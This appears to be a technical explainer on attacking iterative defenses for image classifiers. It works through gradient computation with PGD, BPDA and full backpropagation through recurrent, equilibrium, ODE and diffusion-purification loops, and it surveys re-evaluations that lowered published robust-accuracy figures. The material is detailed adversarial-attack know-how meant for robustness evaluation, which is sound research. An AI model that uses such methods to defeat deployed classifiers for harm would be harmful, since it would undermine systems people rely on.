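# Computing Attack Gradients Through Iterative Defenses for Image Classifiers

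## Looping defenses and the gradient an attacker needs

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Small changes to those pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make it return the wrong label. A picture altered to cause this error is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many defenses, some of which loop through many updates to an internal state or to the picture itself before returning a label. These iterative defenses include recurrent networks with feedback, networks that settle into an equilibrium, and systems that clean a picture over hundreds of steps before classifying it.

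Testing a defense means attacking it, and the standard attacks use a gradient. They compute how the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, changes with each pixel. In an iterative defense, this computation has to go back through the whole loop, which may need more memory than the hardware has. The resulting gradient may also be close to zero, enormous, or different on every run. An attack with a bad gradient usually fails, and the failure alone doesn't show whether the gradient was bad or the defense is robust.

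### The attacker, the budget and the score

Let an image x have true label y. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that is within a small distance of x and that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker can aim for one particular wrong label or accept any of them. Papers that propose defenses usually test attacks that accept any wrong label, because this goal is easier for the attacker.

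This section assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and how the defense works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) withhold only the random numbers that a randomized defense draws at test time; the attacker still knows their distribution. They also set no artificial limit on the attacker's computing time, arguing that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. This matters for looping defenses, which are inherently slow.

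A budget limits how much the attacker may change the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define it as a set S of allowed perturbations, most often the set in which no pixel value changes by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

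Within this budget the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the loss L as large as possible. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

x(k+1) = Π[ x(k) + α · sign( ∇L(x(k), y) ) ]

Here k counts attack steps, α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and Π clips any value outside the allowed set back to its edge. The update uses the sign of the gradient because every pixel can change by the same maximum amount, so the step that increases the loss most, to first order, moves each pixel by the full α in whichever direction raises the loss. The size of the gradient therefore doesn't affect the step, even if it is a million times too small, as long as the computer can still represent it. If the entries round to exactly zero, PGD has no direction in which to move the pixels. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable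 Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model where this happened to almost every entry, and dividing the network's output scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work again.

The same paper introduced two tools that most later evaluations use. APGD is a version of PGD that halves its step size when too few recent steps have raised the loss, and then restarts from the best point so far. AutoAttack runs two versions of APGD together with FAB, another gradient attack, and Square Attack, which queries the classifier without using gradients.

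The score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Any measured value is an upper bound on the true one, which depends on the worst perturbation in S. An attack that finds a weaker perturbation makes the classifier look better than it is, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). They re-tested nine defenses that optimize something at test time and found that the reported figures were too high for all nine.

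Measured robust accuracy can be much lower under exact gradients than under approximate ones. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presented DiffPure, a defense that cleans images with a diffusion model, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 under an attack with approximate gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reported 45.69% for the same type of defense at the same budget under an attack with exact gradients. The two test protocols differ in other ways, so the gradient may not account for all of the 25-point difference.

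### Five families of loop

One line of notation covers all the loops in question:

z(t+1) = F(z(t), x), for t = 0, 1, …, T−1

The state z is what the loop carries from one step to the next, F is the update map, T is the number of steps, and the loss depends on the last state z(T). Unrolling means writing out the T steps as one network with T layers, which ordinary backpropagation can differentiate.

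**Recurrent feedback.** *Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) adds feedback connections, from higher layers to lower ones, to two networks already trained on photographs. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, an idea from neuroscience called predictive coding. At every timestep, a layer's new activity is a weighted sum of four terms: the signal from below (weight 0.8 by default), the prediction from above (0.1), its own previous activity (0.1), and a correction that reduces the prediction error (0.01). The state z is the activity of all these layers, and F is one sweep through them.

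**Equilibrium models.** *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) studies networks that apply the same layer indefinitely. In the cases studied, the state tends to converge to a fixed point z⋆, where z⋆ = F(z⋆, x), and the model computes its output from z⋆. Convergence is certain from any starting state when F is contractive, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor; *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) gives a recent statement of this condition. Bai and colleagues worked on text, but Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, trained such models as CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked them. In practice, these models usually find z⋆ with a root-finding routine such as Broyden's method and seldom iterate F directly. Broyden's method takes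 fewer steps because it keeps a running estimate of an inverse matrix, which has to be counted as part of the state in the notation above.

**Neural differential equations.** Many networks update their state by adding something to it. As the additions get smaller and the layers more numerous, the stack approaches a differential equation. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) proposed using a numerical solver for that equation. The simplest solver, Euler's method, gives the loop z(t+1) = z(t) + h · f(z(t), t), where h is the length of a time step and f is a neural network. The defense SODEF places such an equation after an ordinary feature extractor and relies on the equation's stable equilibrium points to absorb perturbations. Its published robust accuracy was 57.76%. Croce and colleagues reduced it to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the same network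 without the equation.

**Test-time optimization.** In these defenses, the loop is an optimizer that runs afresh for each image. In one defense that Croce and colleagues examined, gradient descent chooses offsets to add to the network's internal activations. The aim is to bring them closer to what a simple compressed model of normal activity can reconstruct. The offsets are the state, and F is one descent step. The published robust accuracy was 34.5% at the small budget of 2/255, and the re-test found 5.6%.

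**Purification.** The loop can also work on the picture and leave the classifier alone. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, trained a network U that assigns low energy to realistic images, and then ran Langevin dynamics on the input:

z(t+1) = z(t) − (τ²/2) · ∇U(z(t)) + τ · (fresh Gaussian noise)

Each step moves the image toward lower energy and adds random noise, with τ setting the step size. They ran 1,500 steps before classification and measured 54.90% robust accuracy at 8/255, using an approximate gradient. Du and colleagues used exact gradients and reduced a Langevin purifier's robust accuracy to 6.08%, also at 8/255. DiffPure instead adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step.

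Two of these examples don't quite fit the notation. The purifiers draw new noise at each step, and a diffusion model's update also depends on how much noise remains. Fixing the random draws makes the loop deterministic, and including the step counter in the state accounts for the changing noise level.

### Where the image enters

The notation F(z(t), x) covers two kinds of loop. Some use the image x at every step, which is called input re-injection. Others use it only to set the starting state z(0), so their update is z(t+1) = F(z(t)).

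Predify re-injects the image at every step, because its lowest layer is the image and stays constant throughout. Equilibrium models must also re-inject the image, because a contractive loop reaches the same end state from every starting state. If the image only set the starting state, it would not affect the output. The activation-offset defense re-injects the image too, since every descent step runs the network on it again. Langevin purification, DiffPure and the basic form of neural differential equations use the image only to set the starting state.

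An attacker has to read a defense's update rule to know which gradient to compute, because defenses in the same family can update differently. In *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) built a feedback network, CNN-F, that resembles Predify in purpose. But CNN-F encodes the image only once, then updates the encoded features with its own predictions.

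The two designs differ in how many paths connect the pixels to the loss, and the gradient depends on all of them. When the image only sets the starting state, its entire influence passes through all T steps, so anything that weakens or distorts the signal along the way affects all of it. Re-injecting the image at each step also creates shorter paths, the shortest of which passes through only the last step.

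Loops that use the image only as a starting point must remove the perturbation while preserving what the picture shows. Hill and colleagues explain that a Langevin chain that runs long enough loses all information about its starting point, and that their defense works because the chain stays near images of the original class for a long time. They saw almost no robustness with 100 steps or fewer, and the benefit leveled off at around 2,000. They chose 1,500 steps as a compromise, which reduced accuracy on clean images from 95.3% to 84.1%.

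### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 most new defenses were being tested against PGD or something like it, and many appeared to survive. Athalye and colleagues suspected the gradients. They use the term obfuscated gradients for cases in which the construction of a defense denies the attacker a useful gradient, although adversarial examples may still exist, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because the defense contains a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable.
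- Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. A gradient computed for one random draw can be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very deep computation. Athalye and colleagues connect this kind directly with loops: a defense that feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next is, once unrolled, an extremely deep network.

They then examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, each under the threat model in the defense's own paper. The other two were forms of adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples.

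Two of the seven defenses fell into the vanishing-and-exploding-gradients group, and both were purification loops. PixelDefend searches near the input for an image that a generative model considers more probable. Its designers had decided against attacking through the unrolled search, citing vanishing gradients and the computation required, and claimed 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9%. They only partly broke Defense-GAN, which looks for the closest image that a generator network can produce. Their attack worked on 45% of images.

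A loop can have more than one of these gradient problems at once. CNN-F contains activation functions with no proper derivative, and unrolling makes it deep. Huang and colleagues attacked it through the output of the first pass and, separately, end to end through the output of the last pass. The end-to-end attack was weaker, even though it targets the classifier's actual answer. They attributed this to the approximated activations and the depth. They were right to report accuracy under the stronger attack, but the accuracy under an end-to-end attack with a good gradient remains unknown.

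### What an attacker can do about a loop

An attacker can compute the exact gradient by backpropagating through every step the defense ran. A naive implementation stores every intermediate state, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. Nie and colleagues gave this as their reason for not backpropagating through DiffPure this way. Du and colleagues store the states outside the graphics card's memory and recompute each step when they need it. Even an exact gradient can vanish, explode or vary from run to run, because these are properties of the loop.

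When a loop has a mathematical limit, an attacker can sometimes compute the gradient from that limit without retracing the loop's steps. At a fixed point, the equation z⋆ = F(z⋆, x) determines how z⋆ responds to x, so the attacker only needs to solve one linear system. For a differential equation, the adjoint method obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. Both methods need little memory, but they assume an idealized loop that the defense's actual loop may not match. For example, Yang and colleagues note that a general equilibrium model is not guaranteed to converge on a perturbed input.

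An attacker can also run the real defense on the forward pass and replace it with a simpler function on the backward pass. This is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For purifiers, the replacement is often the identity function, because a purified image looks much like the original. Hill and colleagues tested their own defense this way.

An attacker can also avoid computing the loop's gradient. One way is to compute the adversarial image on a surrogate, a model that is smoother or takes less compute, and hope that the image also fools the defense. Croce and colleagues attacked SODEF this way, using the robust classifier from which its designers had taken the feature extractor. Another way is to query the defense and use its outputs. The RayS attack, which they used against a different defense, needs only the predicted label.

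## Backpropagation through every step of the loop

The chain rule is enough to compute the full gradient through every step the defense ran. But the image can affect the loss through many paths, and a program that omits some of them will usually return an incomplete gradient instead of an error.

### The chain rule over T steps

Two matrices describe how a small change to the image passes through one step of the loop. The step Jacobian J(t) contains the derivatives of the new state z(t+1) with respect to the old state z(t). The input Jacobian B(t) contains the derivatives of z(t+1) with respect to the image x while z(t) stays fixed. If S(t) is the total derivative of z(t) with respect to the image, then

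S(t+1) = J(t) · S(t) + B(t)

J(t) · S(t) is the change that arrives through the old state, and B(t) is the change that enters directly at this step. If the loop uses the image only as its starting state, every B(t) is zero and S(0) is the identity matrix. If the loop re-injects the image but starts from a fixed state, S(0) is zero.

Applying the rule T times gives a sum:

S(T) = J(T−1) ⋯ J(0) · S(0) + Σ J(T−1) ⋯ J(t+1) · B(t), summed over t = 0, …, T−1

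Each term covers the influence that enters at one point in the loop, multiplied by the Jacobian of every later step. Influence that enters at the last step is therefore not multiplied by any. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final state z(T), the full gradient is S(T)ᵀ · g.

Nobody computes it by building these matrices. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each step Jacobian of a purifier, whose state is an image, has about 9.4 million entries. For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels the figure is about 23 billion. Reverse-mode differentiation, which is what backpropagation does, avoids the matrices by working from the loss backwards. Since g is a vector, multiplying it by the last Jacobian gives another vector, and so on down to the first step:

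a(T) = g

a(t) = J(t)ᵀ · a(t+1), for t = T−1, …, 0

∇L(x) = S(0)ᵀ · a(0) + Σ B(t)ᵀ · a(t+1)

The vector a(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the state z(t). *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) presents a toolkit for attacking diffusion purifiers that computes J(t)ᵀ · a(t+1) without computing J(t). The program recomputes the step's output, multiplies it entry by entry with a(t+1), which it treats as a constant, and adds up the results. Differentiating this sum with respect to z(t) gives a(t). Differentiating it with respect to x gives B(t)ᵀ · a(t+1), which the program adds to a running total. Each of these operations takes only a small multiple of the compute needed to run the step once. The backward pass needs every state z(t), in reverse order, which accounts for the memory use.

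### A scalar example

Take the loop z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) + 0.1 x, where the state and the "image" are single numbers and T = 50. At every step J = 0.9 and B = 0.1. Starting from z(0) = 0, the derivative of the final state is

0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁴⁹) = 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

The last ten steps contribute 0.65 of this total and the first ten contribute about 0.01.

If x sets only the starting state and is not re-injected at each step, then z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) with z(0) = x, and the derivative is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. This gradient is about 190 times smaller than with re-injection, even though the step Jacobian and the number of steps are the same.

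Both numbers are exact. With re-injection, the state settles at x, so the output follows the input. Without re-injection, the state decays toward zero from any starting point, so the output barely depends on x.

A loop can also both start from x and re-inject it. Its derivative is then the sum of the two contributions, which is exactly 1 here because the state starts at x and never moves. An attacker who differentiates only through the starting state would get 0.005. This error would be harmless for a single number, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. With thousands of pixels, however, the two contributions can have opposite signs at any given pixel, and omitting the larger one can move the attack in the wrong direction.

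### Steps that are themselves gradients

Many of these defenses take a gradient step at each pass through the loop. They lower some objective E, which may depend on the image as well as the state:

z(t+1) = z(t) − η · ∇E(z(t), x)

Here ∇E is the gradient of E with respect to z, and η is the step size. Since the step contains a first derivative, its Jacobians contain second derivatives. J(t) is the identity matrix minus η times the Hessian of E, which is the matrix of second derivatives of E with respect to z. B(t) is −η times the matrix of mixed second derivatives of E, taken once with respect to z and once with respect to x.

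The scalar loop, for example, updates z to z − 0.1 (z − x), which is gradient descent on E = (z − x)²/2 with step size 0.1. Without re-injecting x, the loop is gradient descent on z²/2.

To take such a step, a program has to call its differentiation routine during the forward pass. Kassis and colleagues point out that these routines, by default, return the gradient as plain numbers with no record of how it depends on the inputs. Most users want only first derivatives, and keeping the record costs memory. When the attacker later backpropagates through the loop, every second derivative is missing: J(t) becomes the identity and B(t) becomes zero. The effect on the scalar loop depends on where x enters:

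| Scalar loop, T = 50 | Exact derivative | Derivative without second-order terms |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0, re-injects x | 0.995 | 0 |
| Starts at x, no re-injection | 0.005 | 1 |
| Starts at x, re-injects x | 1 | 1 |

In the two loops that start at x, the program finishes without an error because the term z(t) in the update still carries a derivative back to the start. The agreement in the last row is a coincidence of this example. A check that takes little compute is to change x slightly, run the loop again and compare the change in the output with the derivative.

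Diffusion purifiers without guidance mostly avoid the problem. Their networks output each step's direction, so the forward pass never has to call the differentiation routine, and ordinary backpropagation gives the full Jacobian of each step.

### Energy networks with piecewise-linear activations

Sometimes the second derivatives are actually zero, and no software setting can change that. The Langevin purifier of Hill and colleagues moves the image down the gradient of an energy network U. The network's activation function, the leaky ReLU, leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.05.

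Consider an image for which no unit in the network has an input of exactly zero. A small enough change to the image leaves every unit on the same side of zero, so each activation just multiplies by a constant, 1 or 0.05. The whole network is then a chain of linear operations, and around this image

U(z) = w · z + b

for some fixed w and b. The gradient of U is w, a constant, so its Hessian is zero. Images that put some unit at exactly zero do exist, but they make up a vanishing share of all images. Almost everywhere, then, the step Jacobian is

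J(t) = I − (τ²/2) · 0 = I

The random noise in a Langevin step doesn't change the step's Jacobian, because the noise is a constant once drawn. The product of 1,500 identity matrices is the identity, so the full gradient equals g, the classifier's gradient at the purified image. The loop affects the gradient only by determining where the attacker evaluates g. BPDA with the identity as its backward function would give the same vector.

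The argument holds only if the loop descends the network's output itself. If the loop descends a curved function of that output, such as a cross-entropy loss, the curvature of that function remains.

The derivative is correct here but still a poor guide, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let U(z) = |z| and let the loop take steps of 0.1 toward lower U. After 50 steps, every starting point between −5 and 5 ends up within 0.1 of zero. The loop has removed nearly all the differences between inputs, yet its derivative is 1 almost everywhere, since each step only adds or subtracts 0.1. The output is a sawtooth function of the starting point, rising with slope 1, dropping suddenly and rising again. All the purification happens in the drops, where the derivative doesn't exist. The energy network behaves similarly in thousands of dimensions, with ∇U changing suddenly wherever a unit crosses zero.

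Du and colleagues ran into this when they tried to attack Hill's defense with exact gradients. Their solution was to change the defense. They kept the architecture, replaced the leaky ReLU with a smooth function and trained the energy network again. The replacement is

0.51x + 0.49 √(x² + 0.0001) − 0.0049

whose slope rises smoothly from 0.02 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. Nearly all of its curvature lies within a few hundredths of zero, but that is enough to give the step Jacobian something besides the identity.

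The retrained defense had a robust accuracy of 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under the full gradient. Both attacks used PGD with 100 steps on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images, with 20 random runs per gradient, so the comparison isolates the effect of the gradient well. The gap is strong evidence that the identity approximation can make a defense look robust when it fails almost completely.

Du and colleagues also compare the 6.08% with the 54.90% that Hill's group reported, but this comparison is weaker because the figures come from two different energy networks. They tested the original network only with BPDA, which left 53.50%. The two networks have similar accuracy under that attack and on clean images, so the original is probably fragile too. But retraining may also have produced an energy surface that is easier to attack. A direct test would be to run the adversarial images found on the smooth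 network through the original one. So far, the results show only that the original's robust accuracy is at most about 54%. Du and colleagues leave defenses with non-smooth activations to future work.

Their appendix also attributes the weak attack on the original network to the slope of 0.05, which shrinks the gradient at every layer. This can't be the main cause, because the smooth replacement has an even smaller slope of 0.02 for very negative inputs, and the attack on it worked.

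### Two defenses that only needed ordinary backpropagation

Some published figures fell without any such difficulty the first time anyone backpropagated through the defense. Croce and colleagues found two clear cases among the nine test-time defenses they examined, both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Yoon, Hwang and Lee proposed a purifier in 2021 that adds noise to the image and then takes ten steps guided by a score network, which is trained to output the direction in which images become more probable. The defense runs the purifier ten times and averages the classifier's outputs. They reported 69.71% robust accuracy. The strongest attack they tested was PGD with BPDA, which again replaced the purifier with the identity in the backward pass. But the loop consists of forward passes through a differentiable network, so BPDA was unnecessary. Croce and colleagues backpropagated through the loop, ran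 only ten steps of APGD and measured 33.7% robust accuracy.

Their gradient ignored how the defense's step size depends on the image, a simplification they made after finding that including this dependence didn't improve the attack. They also averaged each gradient over 200 random runs to reduce noise, which may account for part of the drop. The purifier still helped, since the classifier alone scored 0% under attack, but it made classification 176 times slower.

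The other case, from Qian and colleagues (also 2021), has a loop of only one step. A second network is trained to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones, and the defense takes a single gradient step that makes that network more likely to classify the image as clean. The step may change each pixel by up to twice the attacker's limit. Qian and colleagues reported 65.07% after testing the defense on adversarial images computed on various models without the purification step. Images computed on the defense's own underlying classifier fooled the defense less often than images computed on an unrelated one. This should have raised suspicion, because it suggests that the classifier's gradients were a poor guide for the attack.

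Croce and colleagues changed the published code only to let gradients flow through the purification step. They attacked the complete defense with APGD, using up to 100 restarts, and robust accuracy fell to 12.6%. The underlying classifier scored 7.7% when they attacked it properly, so purification added about five points. The restarts and the switch from borrowed images to a direct attack also contributed to the fall, and the original testers could have used all three methods.

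### When the image acts only through guidance

Guided purifiers try to preserve more of the input image by comparing the current state with that image at each denoising step and pulling the state toward it. The pull is usually the gradient of a distance, so backpropagating through it to the image requires second derivatives of that distance, as in the scalar example with re-injection.

GDMP, a guided purifier from 2022, starts from a noisy copy of the image and also uses the image as guidance. Kassis and colleagues measured the gradient for one CIFAR-10 image with and without the guidance terms, for loops of up to 36 steps. At 36 steps, the two differed by more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient, so the incomplete gradient was far too large. Dropping the second derivative in the scalar loop without re-injection causes a smaller error of the same kind, changing the gradient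 from 0.005 to 1.

They conclude that the incomplete gradient is essentially meaningless for an attack. The measurement doesn't establish this, because it concerns the gradient's size, and PGD and APGD use only its signs. Attack results are better evidence, and they suggest a smaller effect. With one purification per image, the complete gradient left GDMP at 19.53%, compared with 24.53% under the best earlier approximation.

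The guidance terms matter more when they are the only connection between the input image and the output, as in *MimicDiffusion* (Song and Lai, 2023). This defense starts from pure noise, so S(0) is zero and the entire gradient comes from the B(t) terms. On CIFAR-10 the loop has 100 steps, and guidance acts on roughly 30 of them in the middle. At each of these, the defense estimates the finished image and measures its Manhattan distance to the input (the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values). It then moves the state to reduce that distance. A second guidance term does the same with enlarged copies of both images.

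Song and Lai reported 92.67% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, less than a point below the 93.32% on clean images. Kassis and colleagues attributed the result to broken gradients. With second derivatives switched off, the software would record no dependence of the loss on the image. They restored the guidance terms and attacked again with 128 random purifications per image. They measured 25.78% robust accuracy when the defense took a majority vote over the purifications, and 2.73% when a single wrong label among them was enough to count as a success for the attacker.

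The 2.73% is not comparable with the original score because a defense that mislabels about 7% of clean images on a single try can easily make a mistake somewhere in 128 tries, even without an attack. The majority vote favors the defense, though, and the fall from 92.67% to 25.78% is far too large for the scoring method to explain. The adversarial images count against the defense regardless of how the attacker found them.

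The explanation is less certain than the result. For each pixel, the gradient of a Manhattan distance is +1 if the estimate is brighter than the input and −1 if it is darker. A tiny change to the input almost never flips a sign, so by the published formula, the mixed second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and so is the exact gradient of the whole defense. Turning second derivatives back on would leave that gradient at zero almost everywhere. Either the code that Kassis and colleagues attacked computes something smoother than the formula, or some other part of the attack produced the adversarial images.

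Song and Lai chose the Manhattan distance because of these signs. They prove that if every pixel of the estimate differs from the clean image by more than the attacker's budget, the perturbation cannot flip any sign, and the guidance is the same as for the clean image. In that case, the zero derivative correctly shows that the attack has no effect on the guidance. If any pixel is closer to the clean image, its sign can flip and the output can jump, which a zero derivative does not show.

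Their comparison of distances doesn't settle which effect dominates. Under AutoAttack, the Manhattan version scored 89.10% and an otherwise similar version with Euclidean distance scored 57.07%. They took the gap as a sign that the perturbation no longer got through, but we would also expect a gap if the Manhattan distance had only removed the attacker's gradient. The 57.07% raises a question about the software explanation too. If the program had dropped all second derivatives, the attacker would have had no gradient through either version, and Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that needs no gradient, would have had to cause the damage to the Euclidean one.

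## Why gradients shrink when a loop contracts

In many iterative defenses, each step brings nearby states closer together, so the starting image has less influence on the state with each step. The gradient can therefore be close to zero even when the program records every derivative correctly.

### Two bounds

A loop contracts if there is a number q below 1 such that, for a given image x and any two states z and z′,

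‖F(z, x) − F(z′, x)‖ ≤ q · ‖z − z′‖

The bars denote Euclidean length, and q is the contraction factor. The convergence guarantee mentioned earlier follows from this condition by Banach's fixed-point theorem, as Sato and Iiduka (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*.

If z′ is very close to z, the condition implies that the step Jacobian J(t) cannot stretch any vector by more than q. The recursion S(t+1) = J(t) · S(t) + B(t) then bounds S(t) for each way the image can enter the loop.

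If the image only sets the starting state, each of the T steps multiplies the sensitivity by at most q, so

‖∇L(x)‖ ≤ q^T · ‖g‖

where g is again the loss gradient at the final state.

Now suppose the loop starts from a fixed state and re-injects the image, and that no B(t) stretches a vector by more than b. The influence that enters at the last step contributes at most b, the influence from the step before at most qb, and so on:

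‖∇L(x)‖ ≤ b · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(T−1)) · ‖g‖ ≤ b/(1 − q) · ‖g‖

This limit doesn't depend on T, and the gradient need not vanish however long the loop runs. The earlier scalar loop had q = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so its limit is 1, and its derivative after 50 steps was 0.995.

Without re-injection, a loop that contracts everywhere steadily shrinks the differences between images. Two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most 55.4 apart. With q = 0.8, the loop brings any two of them within 0.0008 of each other after 50 steps, and within about 10⁻⁸ after 100. In exact arithmetic, a final layer could magnify these differences, but on a real computer, rounding soon destroys most of them.

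A useful classifier of this kind therefore needs several attractors, which are states that the loop returns to after a small displacement. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. SODEF, the defense built on a differential equation, uses stable equilibrium points as its attractors. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, train the network so that the image features from which the equation starts lie near these points. They warn that equilibrium points of different classes may lie close together, leaving each with only a tiny stable neighborhood. To counter this, they fix the final layer's weights so that the directions for different classes are as far apart as possible.

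### A loop with two basins

The simplest example has a single number as its state:

z(t+1) = z(t) + 0.1 · (z(t) − z(t)³)

The loop's fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. The derivative of one step is 1.1 − 0.3z², which is 1.1 at zero and 0.8 at both −1 and 1. The loop therefore pushes states away from zero and pulls them toward −1 or 1. A state that starts between 0 and 1 ends near 1, and one that starts between −1 and 0 ends near −1.

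Let the starting state be a one-pixel image with value 0.05, let the sign of the final state be the label, and let the attacker change the pixel by up to 0.1. The gradient is the product of the step derivatives along the path:

| Steps T | Final state from 0.05 | Gradient at 0.05 | Final state from −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.129 | 2.55 | −0.129 |
| 50 | 0.992 | 0.37 | −0.992 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | −1.000 |

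The gradient first grows, reaching about 8.1 after 28 steps, because the state is still moving away from zero. It then shrinks, eventually by a fifth at each step. Based on the gradient at T = 200, moving the start from 0.05 to −0.05 should change the output by about 10⁻¹⁶, but the output actually changes by 2 and the label flips.

The final state after 200 steps, plotted against the starting value, forms two plateaus separated by a cliff. The slope is almost zero on the plateaus, but at a starting value of zero it is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. Running the loop longer flattens the plateaus further but doesn't move the cliff. The gradient at the original image therefore approaches zero, while the nearest adversarial example stays just over 0.05 away.

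Checking the gradient against the effect of a small change in the input catches missing derivatives, but it won't reveal this problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, the state stops changing at around step 100, and from then on starting values of 0.05 and 0.0501 usually give identical outputs. The measured effect is then zero, which agrees with the tiny gradient.

SODEF's re-test shows that stable equilibrium points don't necessarily keep an attacked image in the right basin. Part of the original evaluation used images that AutoAttack had computed on the classifier without the equation. Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so most of these images were unmodified. On 1,000 test images, this transfer attack left SODEF at 60.9% accuracy. Replacing AutoAttack with APGD, which raised the loss as far as possible on every image, lowered accuracy to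 the 52.2% mentioned earlier. Croce and colleagues didn't test whether shrinking gradients had weakened the direct attacks in the original evaluation.

A stability proof is not enough either, unless it gives the size of the perturbations it covers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* that their differential-equation block is stable: for any tolerance δ, there is a radius ε such that input changes smaller than ε alter the output by at most δ, however long the equation runs. But the theorem gives no value for ε to compare with an attack budget. When the solver used fixed time steps, networks with this block in the first layer scored 0% on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of about 8/255. This may be partly because the proof covers only the equation, which a solver with large steps doesn't follow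 exactly.

### When a small gradient hurts the attack

PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so shrinking alone doesn't stop it. In the two-basin loop with T = 200, the gradient is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, which a 32-bit floating-point number can represent with the correct sign. With a step size of 0.03, PGD moves the pixel from 0.05 to 0.02 and then to −0.01, which flips the label on the second step. If the program converts the gradient to a 16-bit floating-point number, whose smallest positive value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD never moves the pixel.

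**Underflow.** A number underflows when it is too small for its format. This happens in two stages. Below a certain size the format keeps fewer and fewer digits, and some hardware settings replace the number with zero immediately. Further down, it rounds to zero in any case. For a gradient that starts at size 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, the step counts are:

| Format | Starts losing digits | Rounds to zero |
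|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 44 steps | 78 steps |
| 32-bit | 392 steps | 466 steps |
| 64-bit | 3,175 steps | 3,340 steps |

Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has about the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits.

The counts in the last column apply to the exact value of 0.8^T. If a program rounds after every multiplication, the result can stop shrinking before it reaches zero. In half precision, 0.8 times the second-smallest positive number rounds back to that same number, so the result stays at 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The entries of a long gradient vector then take only a handful of values, and when the next step back adds and subtracts them, the results can have the wrong sign.

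**Saturated softmax.** The gradient may already be tiny before it enters the loop. If it starts at 10⁻⁶ instead of 1, it rounds to zero in half precision after 16 steps instead of 78. The usual cause is the cross-entropy loss, which uses the softmax function to turn the classifier's scores into probabilities. The loss's derivative with respect to each wrong class's score is that class's probability, and for the right class it is the probability minus 1. When the classifier is very confident and correct, all these derivatives are close to zero. With two classes and 32-bit numbers, the right class's probability rounds to exactly 1 when its score leads by about 17, so the derivative with respect to that score becomes zero.

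A margin loss avoids this by using the scores directly. The simplest version is the highest wrong score minus the right score, and its derivatives with respect to those scores are 1 and −1 however far apart the two scores are. Croce and Hein also divide this difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying every score by a constant does not change the loss.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep the cross-entropy loss but rescale the scores at every attack step to make the relevant part of the gradient as large as possible. One CIFAR-10 model in their comparison, the same defense in which Croce and Hein had found almost all gradient entries equal to zero, gave these results at 8/255:

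| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| PGD, margin loss | 40.07% |
| PGD, rescaled cross-entropy | 40.12% |
| AutoAttack | 39.77% |

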